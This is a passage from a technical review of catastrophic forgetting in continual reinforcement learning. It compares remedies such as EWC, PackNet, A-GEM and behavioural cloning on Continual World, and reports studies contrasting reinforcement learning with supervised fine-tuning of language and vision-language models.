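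Inheriting a critic may even slow learning. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a critic trained for a long time on a fixed dataset carries systematic errors into later practice. The paper proposes starting with a new critic and training it briefly on the old data before the policy begins to change, because a completely untrained critic could mislead the actor and ruin a good policy. In Continual World, the critic learned from the agent's own practice, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

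A bad critic can also make an actor lose a skill. *Cal-QL* (2023) describes this in agents that first learn from a fixed dataset, with a critic trained to underestimate values, and then practise. Suppose the actor's usual action is worth 0.8, but the critic values it at 0.3. If the agent tries a worse action during practice and learns that it is worth 0.4, training pushes the actor towards that action until the critic corrects its estimate for the usual one. The critic's error causes the loss, even though the features and the actor's weights were fine when practice began. In *Cal-QL*'s experiments, performance dipped until the value estimates had adjusted, then started to improve. Some of the agents that Zhou and colleagues trained without their original dataset never recovered.

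Agents such as DQN have no separate actor, so their critic needs protection from forgetting. In a 2023 study, Liu and colleagues trained 360 such agents with target networks on two small control problems. Interference, measured as how much updates increased the TD errors on a varied set of stored experiences, correlated strongly with how far an agent's performance fell below its earlier best. Networks with larger hidden layers, up to 512 units, tended to have more interference and larger drops in performance, unlike the much larger regularised critics in later work.

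## Which remedies work, and what do they show about the cause?

Under plain sequential training, updates for the new task move the shared weights, the moved weights change the agent's behaviour on old tasks, and no old data arrives to correct the change. Remedies interrupt this sequence at different steps, so each one also tests part of the explanation. Wołczyk and colleagues compared several of them in 2021 on the twenty training periods of Continual World. The last two rows below come from a second study by Wołczyk and colleagues, published in 2022:

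| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Success when learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Perfect memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 | 0.19 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
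| ClonEx-SAC | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

The last column is the sum of final success and forgetting. The 2022 study also reran EWC and PackNet and got 0.61 for EWC and 0.80 for PackNet, so the two sets of results are comparable.

A-GEM and perfect memory both ended with performance near zero. The A-GEM agent learned the tasks as well as an unprotected agent but then forgot them, while the agent with perfect memory hardly learned them. EWC almost stopped the forgetting, but its agent reached only 0.62 on new tasks, compared with 0.78 for the unprotected agent.

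That 0.78 is what an agent would end at with plain sequential training if it saved a copy of its actor after every task and used the right copy at test time. It would forget nothing, but it would have to store about 4 million weights. EWC and L2 do worse than this. PackNet does about as well with far fewer weights, and only the two methods that copy old behaviour clearly do better. To exceed 0.78, a method has to make new tasks easier to learn as well as protect the old ones.

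### Penalising changes to important weights

Once an agent has fully learned task A, with weights θ*, a later change d = θ − θ* raises A's loss by about ½ dᵀ H_A d, the curvature term of the Taylor expansion, where H_A is the Hessian of A's loss at θ*. If the agent stored H_A, it could add this amount to task B's loss and account for the damage to A without keeping any of A's data. But H_A has an entry for every pair of weights, or 40 billion entries for a trunk of 200,000 weights.

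EWC replaces H_A with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the weights affect the policy's action probabilities. It then keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, one number Fᵢ per weight. The loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the average of (∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θᵢ)² over states s from task A and the actions a that the old policy takes there. Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, describe the same penalty in terms of probability. After task A, a normal distribution centred on θ* approximates which weights are plausible, and this distribution becomes the starting assumption for task B.

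In reinforcement learning, the Fisher matrix F is the curvature of the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, not the curvature of the return. For a small weight change d, ½ dᵀ F d is roughly how far the agent's action probabilities on task A have moved. EWC therefore discourages any departure from the old actions, including departures that would not reduce reward.

The robot arm's policy gives each of its four action numbers a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. Wołczyk and colleagues show that each action number then contributes

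(∂μ/∂θᵢ)² / σ² + 2 (∂σ/∂θᵢ)² / σ²

to Fᵢ. A weight is important if changing it shifts the arm's movement by a lot compared with the movement's random variation. They averaged this over 2,560 states from the replay buffer at the end of each task.

The penalty prevents forgetting in the two-weight network. Task A has input (1, 0) and solution w = (1, 0). If the output is the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the Fisher value is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, because the second weight has no effect on A's output. Training on B then minimises ½(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)². For any positive λ, the minimum is w = (1, 2), which solves B and leaves A's output at 1. Training without the penalty ended at (2, 1), which doubled A's output.

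Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix causes problems when a task's output depends on a combination of weights. Suppose A's input is (1, 1) instead, so that its output depends only on the sum of the two weights. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves A's output unchanged. The full Fisher matrix gives this change a penalty of zero, but the diagonal penalises it. If B has the input (1, −1) and a target of 3, learning B requires exactly this kind of change. With λ = 2, the diagonal penalty stops B's output at 2 without any benefit to A.

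Keeping only the diagonal can also protect too little. If both weights rise by 1, dᵀ F d is 4 with the full matrix and 2 with the diagonal. With 100 weights that all push the output the same way, the diagonal would understate the damage a hundredfold.

Even so, the diagonal carries useful information. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), the paper that introduced EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on the Atari game Breakout. Adding the same amount of noise to every weight hurt the agent's performance more than adding less noise to weights with high Fisher values. With EWC, one agent learned many games in sequence without catastrophic forgetting, but it scored lower than ten agents that each learned a single game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest the approximation as one possible reason.

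The L2 agent in the table, which penalises all weight changes equally, supports the same conclusion. It forgot as little as the EWC agent but learned much less, with a final success of 0.43 against 0.60. The harm a weight change does to an old task therefore depends on which weights move, as the curvature account predicts, and an agent that protects the weights important to old tasks has more freedom to learn new tasks.

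EWC helped much less in the parking study. Nolle and colleagues added it to PPO, using a version that keeps one running total of the importance values and shrinks it at each new task. Across five settings, backward transfer improved from −0.904 to between −0.820 and −0.764, so the agent still lost most of its old skills. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 10 left backward transfer almost unchanged and cut the small benefit that earlier tasks gave to later ones from 0.067 to 0.031. The penalty may have been too weak. Wołczyk and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.01 to 100,000 and chose 10,000, but the two studies' values aren't directly comparable because the right λ depends on the scale of the loss.

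A better approximation of the matrix does not necessarily improve EWC. Wang and colleagues trained a robot policy on the ten Continual World tasks by imitating 2,500 scripted demonstrations of each, without rewards. Their EWC used a matrix that captures the single direction in which the loss curves most, including how weights act together. It finished at 17.6% success, against 17.9% for plain sequential training. They explain that the penalty describes the old loss only near the old solution. If the new task has no good solution nearby, the agent either moves far away, where the penalty is inaccurate, or fails to learn the task.

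### Giving each task its own weights

PackNet gives each task its own weights to train instead of penalising changes to shared ones. After training on a task, it selects the weights that matter most for that task, which make up 5% of the network in the twenty-task sequence. It retrains them for 100,000 steps on data the agent has already collected, then freezes them. Later tasks can use the frozen weights but can change only the free ones. A mask records which weights belong to which task, so at test time the agent can rebuild the exact network it had for an earlier task, such as hammering.

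PackNet guarantees zero forgetting by design, but its results still help test the explanation. Its agents kept no old data and their critics were free to forget, yet protecting the actor's weights was enough to preserve every skill. This supports the inference that forgetting happens through changes to the actor's trunk. The results also rule out a shortage of capacity as the cause, because each task added only about 10,000 trunk weights of its own and average performance was still 0.80.

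PackNet kept its lead in other sequences. Its final score was 0.72, against 0.53 for EWC, over 20 random orders of ten tasks, and 0.70 against 0.44 on sequences of 30 tasks. However, its training sometimes diverged near task switches until Wołczyk and colleagues very strictly limited the size of the gradients. They suspect that changing the set of trainable weights so often makes value learning less stable.

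Progressive neural networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, give each task its own network. Each new network has connections from the frozen networks of earlier tasks so that it can use their features. New training overwrites nothing, but the agent gets larger with every task.

### Projecting the gradient

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) lets all the weights change but constrains the direction of each update. The agent keeps a sample of data from each old task. At every update, it computes one gradient, g_new, from new data and another, g_old, from a batch of old data. If the two conflict, it removes from g_new the component that points against g_old, as gradient surgery does, so that a small step leaves the average loss on the old batch roughly unchanged.

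A-GEM would work well in the two-weight network. Task A's gradient starts at zero, so A-GEM doesn't prevent the first harmful step, to w = (1.2, 0.2). There, A's gradient is (0.2, 0) and B's is (−1.6, −1.6). A-GEM projects B's gradient to (0, −1.6), so only the second weight moves from then on. Training ends at (1.2, 1.8), with B solved and A's loss at 0.02 instead of 0.5.

In Continual World, A-GEM's forgetting score was 0.71, almost as high as the 0.73 for plain sequential training. Storing 100,000 samples per task and using larger batches made no significant difference. The small example uses exact gradients, but gradients in reinforcement learning are noisy. Near an old task's solution the true gradient is small, so noise can dominate the estimate. When that happens, the projection removes an almost random direction.

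Wołczyk and colleagues suggest noise and the critic as possible causes of A-GEM's failure. SAC uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, so the gradient for the old hammering task is only as accurate as the critic's current estimates for that task. Gradient surgery did work in multi-task training, where every task supplied fresh data. In the continual setting, the agent probably had no reliable gradient from the old task to compare with, so A-GEM's failure is weak evidence against the idea that conflicting gradients cause forgetting.

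### Rehearsing with rewards or with recorded actions

Perfect memory, the most obvious form of rehearsal, keeps all 20 million steps of experience in SAC's replay buffer, labelled by task, and trains the actor and critic on random batches from it with SAC's usual loss. The agent learned new tasks so slowly that its forward transfer was −1.34. Its score on the first task, hammering, also fell by 0.56, although all the hammering data stayed in the buffer.

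Behavioural cloning keeps much less. At the end of each task, the agent draws 10,000 states from its buffer and records the action distribution that its trained actor gives in each one. During later tasks, every update includes an extra loss on 128 of these states:

extra loss = 100 × average KL divergence between the current and recorded action distributions

The critic has no such loss and adapts freely to the current task. ClonEx-SAC also improves how the agent collects its first data on each new task. The agent tries all its old heads and uses the one with the highest return to select actions for the first 10,000 steps.

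Cloning ended at 0.83 with at most 200,000 stored states, about 1% of what perfect memory kept, so a lack of old data can't explain why perfect memory failed. Cloning trains the network to reproduce fixed, recorded outputs for old states. Perfect memory instead uses SAC's loss, which requires the critic to maintain value estimates for every task at once. The critic's targets contain its own estimates, and the actor learns from any errors that result.

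The 2022 study isolates this difference in pairs of tasks. The agent started the second task with new networks, so the only thing it took from the first was data. The three versions used that data differently, and the study measured how fast the agent learned the second task, over all 100 ordered pairs:

| Use of the first task's data | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
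| Copy the old actor's outputs | 0.01 | 28 | 9 |
| Copy the old actor's and critic's outputs | −0.56 | 3 | 77 |
| Keep the data in SAC's buffer | −0.82 | 4 | 88 |

Old data did no harm when only the actor learned from it, but a lot of harm when the critic also had to fit it. The first two rows differ only in the critic's extra loss, so comparing them isolates its effect.

The third row also has a second problem, which is that old data takes up space in each batch. If the buffer keeps everything and tasks are equally long, new data makes up about 31% of the average batch during the second task and about 2.5% during the twentieth. In a batch of 512, that 2.5% is 13 samples, while an agent without old data gets 128 new samples per batch. Cloning avoids this by drawing its old states in a separate batch. Wołczyk and colleagues found that perfect memory scored no higher than 0.05 with batches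 of 128 and reached between 0.10 and 0.15 with batches of 512. So the crowding matters, but relieving it recovered only a small part of what perfect memory had lost.

Cloning and EWC both penalise changes to the old policy's action probabilities on old states. EWC estimates those changes from importance values computed once, at the end of the old task, while cloning measures them directly at the current weights, however far they have moved. The gap between 0.60 and 0.83 is a rough measure of what EWC loses through its approximations.

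CLEAR, which Rolnick and colleagues introduced in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2019), learns from both rewards and recorded actions. As Pan and colleagues describe it, CLEAR combines behavioural cloning with V-trace, a correction that gives less weight to old actions the current policy would rarely take. This correction lets an algorithm designed for fresh data learn from old data too. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adapts the idea to PPO, with a buffer of the last 5 million experiences. CLEAR also keeps the network's value estimates close to their old values, a constraint that harmed the SAC agents above. The advice to leave the critic free may therefore apply only to SAC and similar agents.

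Later work has moved further towards copying. In *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026), PPO first trains separate teacher policies, and a single network then learns to copy them, five at a time in one experiment. Wang and colleagues' robot policy learned only by imitation, so its rehearsal was also a form of copying. It used generative replay, in which the model generates imitation data for old tasks instead of storing it. Final success on the ten tasks was 85.3%, with 8.2 points of forgetting. Adding the EWC penalty, which had achieved nothing on its own, raised success to 88.3% and cut forgetting to 4.4 points.

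Consistent with the curvature account, Wang and colleagues explain this combination by arguing that rehearsal steers the weights towards a region that suits all the tasks, and that the penalty is accurate as long as the weights stay near that region. The penalty also made old skills quicker to recover. After the switch to the tenth task, the policy with rehearsal alone needed 8,000 updates to regain 90% of its original success on the first task, while the policy with rehearsal and the penalty needed 2. These scores are not directly comparable with ClonEx-SAC's 0.87, because ClonEx-SAC learned from rewards and on a sequence twice as long.

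*RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a large pretrained robot model that learned from demonstrations. The model learned six tasks together, then four more one at a time. On one set of tasks, plain sequential training scored 99.3 on the paper's measure of forgetting and EWC scored 97.5. Replaying three stored demonstrations per old task reduced the score to 15.8, and replaying ten reduced it to 4.9. PackNet scored 88.9, although freezing weights should prevent forgetting. Adapting PackNet to this kind of model may have left some shared weights free to change. *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) similarly reports that EWC reduced forgetting slightly and lowered forward transfer.

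These newer results show that rehearsal works when the old data comes with fixed answers. They provide less evidence about rehearsal with rewards. In one comparison from *ProgAgent* (2026), an agent with a denser reward signal, which measured progress through the task, beat an agent with perfect memory on all three robot tasks tested. The paper concludes that preventing forgetting is not enough if the agent has a poor signal to learn from.

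### Why did replay protect the parking agent?

The parking study seems to contradict this. The SAC agent kept its perpendicular parking skill while its buffer still held the old data, even though it trained on that data with the same kind of loss that failed under perfect memory. Other agents have also done well with reward-based replay. In the mazes that Kessler and colleagues used, an agent with a separate head and buffer for each task reached 0.99, and Nijjer's agent kept three of its four skills.

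Buffer size explains when the parking agent's protection ran out. It cannot explain why replay worked in one study and failed in the other, because perfect memory had a larger buffer and did far worse.

Task similarity is a better candidate. The four parking tasks differ only in the angle of the spaces, while hammering and closing a faucet need different movements and different value estimates. The 2022 study includes an indirect test of this. When the agent inherited its networks as well as its old buffer, forward transfer averaged −0.59 over all 100 task pairs but −0.71 over the 90 pairs with two different tasks, so the ten pairs that repeated the same task must have averaged about +0.5. On average, old data was harmful only when it came from a different task.

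Differences in reward between tasks may matter as much as differences in movement. Nolle and colleagues used a single reward formula for all four parking tasks, so one critic could fit them all on the same scale. Each Continual World task has its own formula, so tasks with larger rewards can dominate the critic's training. Rescaling the values helped in multi-task training, but the perfect-memory agent did not use it, so part of its failure may come from differences in reward scale.

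The parking agent also had a buffer of only 1 million steps, the equivalent of two tasks, so new data soon made up a large share of every batch. The perfect-memory agent had to learn its last tasks from batches that contained few new samples. But the shortage of new data cannot be the whole explanation, because the perfect-memory agent already learned its second task much more slowly than a fresh agent, with a forward transfer of −0.68.

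These factors overlap because similar tasks tend to have similar rewards, and neither study varied one factor alone. The results fit the claim that replaying old experience through the reward-based loss works when one critic can easily represent all the tasks, and becomes harmful as the tasks' values diverge. Copying recorded actions avoids this problem because it does not rely on the critic.

### What protection costs

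Protecting old skills often slows the learning of new ones. EWC's forward transfer of −0.17 means that its agent learned more slowly than one that started from scratch, while plain sequential training gave a gain of 0.20. One might still expect protection to help with new tasks, because an agent can only reuse what it remembers. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this in 2021 with eight sequences of three tasks, in which the first task was a good preparation for the third and the second was a poor one. These are the forward transfers to the third task, including the case where the agent skipped the second:

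| Sequence | Second task skipped | Plain sequential training | PackNet | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer, close window, close faucet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Close window, press handle, unplug peg | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Average of all eight | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

In the first sequence, training on window closing erased most of the benefit of training on hammering, and protection saved part of it. In the second, the unprotected agent lost almost nothing, and the protected agents learned to unplug the peg much more slowly. The unprotected agent did best on average.

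Returning to an old task did not help most protected agents either. In the second round of Continual World, EWC's forward transfer averaged −0.39, compared with 0.02 in the first, even though the agent had kept nearly all of its first-round skills. Each period starts with a new head, so the agent had to relearn the task while penalties for ten earlier tasks restricted its weights. PackNet's forward transfer fell from 0.21 to 0.17, and it set aside another 5% of the weights for each repeated task, although the network already contained a solution.

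ClonEx-SAC is an exception. Its forward transfer was 0.44 on the ten-task sequence and 0.54 on the twenty-task sequence, which runs the same ten tasks twice. This implies forward transfer of about 0.64 in the second round. When the hammering task is repeated, the old hammering head still works, so the agent's first 10,000 steps are full of successful hammering instead of random movements.

Letting the best old head collect the first data also helped EWC, raising its final success from 0.60 to 0.71 and its forward transfer from −0.14 to 0.28. So poor early data caused some of the slow learning that had seemed to come from the penalty. Plain sequential training gained almost nothing (0.20 to 0.21) because its old heads no longer worked. PackNet also gained little, although its old heads still worked, and Wołczyk and colleagues do not explain why.

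Most of these methods also require the current task's identity. PackNet uses it to select a mask, and agents with separate heads use it to select a head. EWC and cloning need a signal when a task ends so that they can record what to protect. PackNet also needs the number of tasks in advance to set how many weights each one may use. When Wołczyk and colleagues gave the agent a single head and the task's identity as an input, EWC's forgetting rose from 0.03 to 0.14 on the ten-task sequence, while PackNet still showed no forgetting. OWL can select a head without being given the task's identity, but only at test time.

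The remaining drawback is memory. EWC doubles the number of stored weights, because it keeps the old weights and their importance values. The original form keeps a separate set for every task, so its storage grows with the number of tasks. Perfect memory more than doubled the training time, while EWC added about 13%.

For agents this small, cloning takes about as much memory as keeping a full copy of the actor for every task. Each stored state has 12 numbers, and the old policy's output adds 8, so 10,000 states take up 200,000 numbers, about as many as there are weights in the actor's trunk. In Continual World, then, the advantage of cloning over saved copies is faster learning on later tasks.

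The balance is different for large robot models, because the network has billions of weights but each stored state includes camera images. Lin and colleagues stored only the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations per task, about 4.9% of the data in 50 full demonstrations, and had the model generate the rest. When they ran the generated actions in a simulator, 44.0% of the sequences succeeded. Using a second network to filter out sequences whose actions didn't match the predicted images raised this to 76.9%. Forgetting was 7.5 on their measure with the filtered data, compared with 4.6 when the model rehearsed all 50 real demonstrations.

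## How does this differ from forgetting in supervised learning?

Updates to shared weights cause forgetting in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The two settings differ in what leads to those updates and what can correct the damage:

| | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data | The experimenter, in advance | The agent's policy, so damage to the policy also changes the data |
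| Training targets | Fixed labels | Rewards, often combined with the critic's own changing estimates |
| Different answers for the same input | Rare, because new classes usually bring new inputs | Common, because two tasks can differ only in their rewards |
| Replaying old data | Works, though the output layer needs more data than the features | Works when the agent copies recorded actions, but can fail when it learns from old rewards |
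| Freezing old features | Often leaves them usable for a new task | Stopped the robot arm's critic from learning |
| Networks that can forget | Usually one | The actor, the critic and sometimes a world model |

Comparing scores across studies isn't enough to tell how much each difference matters, because the networks and tasks also vary. A fairer test trains copies of one model on the same new task, some by supervised learning and some by reinforcement learning. Researchers have mostly done this with language models and vision-language models, which also accept images.

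Supervised fine-tuning trains such a model to reproduce answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. This is a mild form of reinforcement learning by the standards of the table. The prompts come from a fixed list and usually make the task clear, and the most common methods have no critic, so the main remaining difference from supervised fine-tuning is who writes the answers.

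Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every weight is zero.

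### Four comparisons

Four groups reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, though two of their papers now carry a 2026 date.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the longest sequence of tasks, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. Accuracy on each task fell from its best level by an average of 10.4 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. Final average accuracy was 54.0% for supervised fine-tuning and 60.0% for GRPO, compared with 62.9% for supervised training on all the tasks at once.

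Supervised fine-tuning also damaged abilities the model had before the sequence began. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after supervised fine-tuning but rose slightly to 48.3% after GRPO. Supervised training on all seven tasks together still reduced it to 33.2%, so the order of the tasks was not the main cause. ReMax, another reinforcement-learning method, did almost as much damage, reducing accuracy to 35.4%.

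Two features of the experiment favour reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for reinforcement learning (GRPO) than for supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO model also learned some tasks less well, so it may have changed less. On questions about pathology images, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%, about half the gain.

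Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, chose a task that their models could not do at all. They cut a photograph into nine pieces, shuffled them, and asked the model for the correct order. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved none of the puzzles. They then compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of data: bare answers, answers with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and correct answers with reasoning written by the GRPO-trained model itself. These are percentage scores on the puzzles and on two old abilities:

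| Training | Puzzles | Finding a described object | Reading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| GRPO | 66.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Supervised, bare answers | 53.0 | 6.1 | 81.6 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o's reasoning | 70.0 | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| Supervised, the GRPO model's answers | 70.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 |

GRPO needed 27,360 training steps, while supervised training on bare answers needed 200. The three supervised versions used the same settings, so the last three rows differ mainly in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the GRPO model's answers preserved most of the model's earlier ability to find objects, which suggests that the content of the answers matters more than the training algorithm.

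The fall from 88.8 to 6.1 overstates the loss. The test expects the coordinates of a box in a set format, and the model trained on bare puzzle answers often replied with a plain list of numbers, so it may still have been able to find the object.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four text-only models on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other tasks, on mathematics and on safety. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

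| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means the other abilities improved slightly. Both methods used the same learning rate for a given model size, so the learning rate can't explain this gap. With a lower rate, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting but did not reach the same performance on the new task, even with more training.

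Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training dozens of models with each method under different settings, then comparing only the best trade-offs between new and old performance. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning kept more of the old abilities in every case. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities.

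### Four explanations for the gap

The four groups agree on the result but explain it differently. Lai and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's zero weights, which mean that prompts the model always gets right or always gets wrong cause no update, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the given answer every time. They call this explanation empirical and did not measure interference between tasks directly.

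Two results count against this explanation. Chen and colleagues also trained with REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare each answer with its group. It still updates the model when every answer is correct, yet it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO in five of six comparisons with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the sixth, REINFORCE lost 7.7 points and GRPO lost 3.4. The other result comes from Lai and colleagues themselves, who tried to save computation by removing prompts that the model could not answer before training. If such prompts caused no harmful updates, removing them should not have affected forgetting, but the average loss rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. This test is weaker because some of the removed prompts might have become answerable later in training.

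Zhang and colleagues emphasise how probable the training answers were under the original model. The influence that the kernel K describes is symmetric to a first approximation, so training on example x changes the probability of y about as much as training on y would change that of x. If pre-training on old material made an answer fairly probable, training on that answer should therefore do little harm to the old material. The GRPO model's answers were more probable under the original model than GPT-4o's, and they caused less forgetting.

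But training on answers that are probable under the original model does not always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues had each original model write its own training answers, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning. After training on general knowledge this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model changed during fine-tuning but kept training on answers that matched only its original version. When the current model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting.

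This is why Chen and colleagues attribute the protection to on-policy data, meaning answers from the current model. They start from a known link between the two training methods and KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence of the model from the ideal answers, which heavily penalises the model for giving any ideal answer a very low probability. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which penalises the model for producing answers that are improbable under the ideal distribution.

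One simulation compared reinforcement learning and supervised learning using simple bell curves. The ideal distribution had a large old peak and a smaller new one. When the model was a single curve, reinforcement learning forgot more: its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for supervised learning. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost unchanged. Supervised learning reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, because it first stretched the second curve and then shifted probability away from the old peak. When the new peak was further away, reinforcement learning began to forget too.

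### Staying close to the old model

Shenfeld and colleagues make a broader claim, that how much a model's behaviour changes determines how much it forgets. They measured this change as the KL divergence between the old and new model on the new task's prompts. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the old model because it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces.

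One experiment used a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognise pictures of clothing. The network then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, which meant that many different behaviours earned a perfect score.

Suppose the old network is shown a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.50 to "4", 0.08 to "8", 0.02 to "0" and 0.40 to all odd digits together. If the new task accepts any even digit, the nearest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and scales the rest up to 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03. Its KL divergence from the old distribution is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Supervised training on a dataset that labels every even image "0" teaches an equally correct distribution, but its divergence is ln(1/0.02), or 3.9. The supervised network therefore has to change much more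 to reach the same accuracy.

In this experiment, forgetting on the clothing pictures followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, whichever training method produced the network (R² = 0.96). Supervised learning forgot less than reinforcement learning when it was trained on the nearest correct labels, as in the example. A supervised model trained on a reinforcement-learning model's answers also matched that model's trade-off, much as in the puzzle experiment. These results support the view that the choice of solution, not the algorithm itself, controls forgetting.

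The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across two of their models, and in some comparisons higher divergence came with less forgetting. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO on arithmetic produced a divergence of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, while supervised training on the model's own answers to general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. The two tasks may put divergence on different scales because their answers differ in length, but a general law should still account for that difference.

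A model can stay close to the old one without an explicit penalty. GRPO often includes a KL divergence penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues left it out. When Lai and colleagues removed it, final accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

### Five newer tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the earlier tests were too easy. (This is a different group from the one that trained models on an artificial grammar.) The image questions that Lai and colleagues used appeared two to seven years before the model, so its pre-training data may have included similar material. The jigsaw puzzles were new but covered only one skill.

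They built a sequence from five datasets released between May and October 2025: questions from medical textbooks, finding the shortest path through a grid, mathematics with diagrams, visual puzzles and questions about financial charts. They checked how probable the correct answers were under Qwen3-VL-4B before training and found them generally less probable than those in the older benchmark. The model then learned the tasks in this order. These are its average accuracies over the five tasks:

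| Method | Just after learning each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GSPO is a later variant of GRPO without the penalty. Reinforcement learning clearly forgets here, but it loses roughly half to two thirds as much as supervised fine-tuning. Like the forgetting score F, the averages include the last task, which was not followed by any training that could cause forgetting. Over the first four tasks, the losses are a quarter larger, at 28 points for supervised fine-tuning and 18 for GSPO.

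Path-finding accounts for about 60% of the loss in both cases. Its score fell from 85.9% to 43.2% with GSPO and from 72.8% to 5.7% with supervised fine-tuning. The task requires a complete sequence of moves, so a damaged model can score close to zero. Several of the other tasks are multiple-choice, so a model can still score points by guessing.

Part of the supervised fine-tuned model's extra forgetting may come from the format of its answers. The reinforcement-learning models reasoned step by step before answering, while the supervised model had to answer directly. Zhang and colleagues found that supervised training on reasoning causes much less forgetting than training on answers alone.

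Both methods also reduced general ability. The average score on eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5% for the original model to 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 50.9% after GSPO, so the claim that reinforcement learning leaves general ability intact did not hold for this task sequence.

### A bound on forgetting

Luo and colleagues explain these losses by asking where one should measure the change in a model's behaviour. Their answer is a bound on forgetting. Let D be the KL divergence of the new model from the old one, averaged over every token, or piece of text, that the old model would write in answer to the old task's prompts. If answers have at most H tokens and rewards vary by at most B, then

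|old score − new score| ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

The proof has three steps. First, two models' average rewards can differ by at most B times the total variation distance between the models, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. Third, the KL divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, or H × D.

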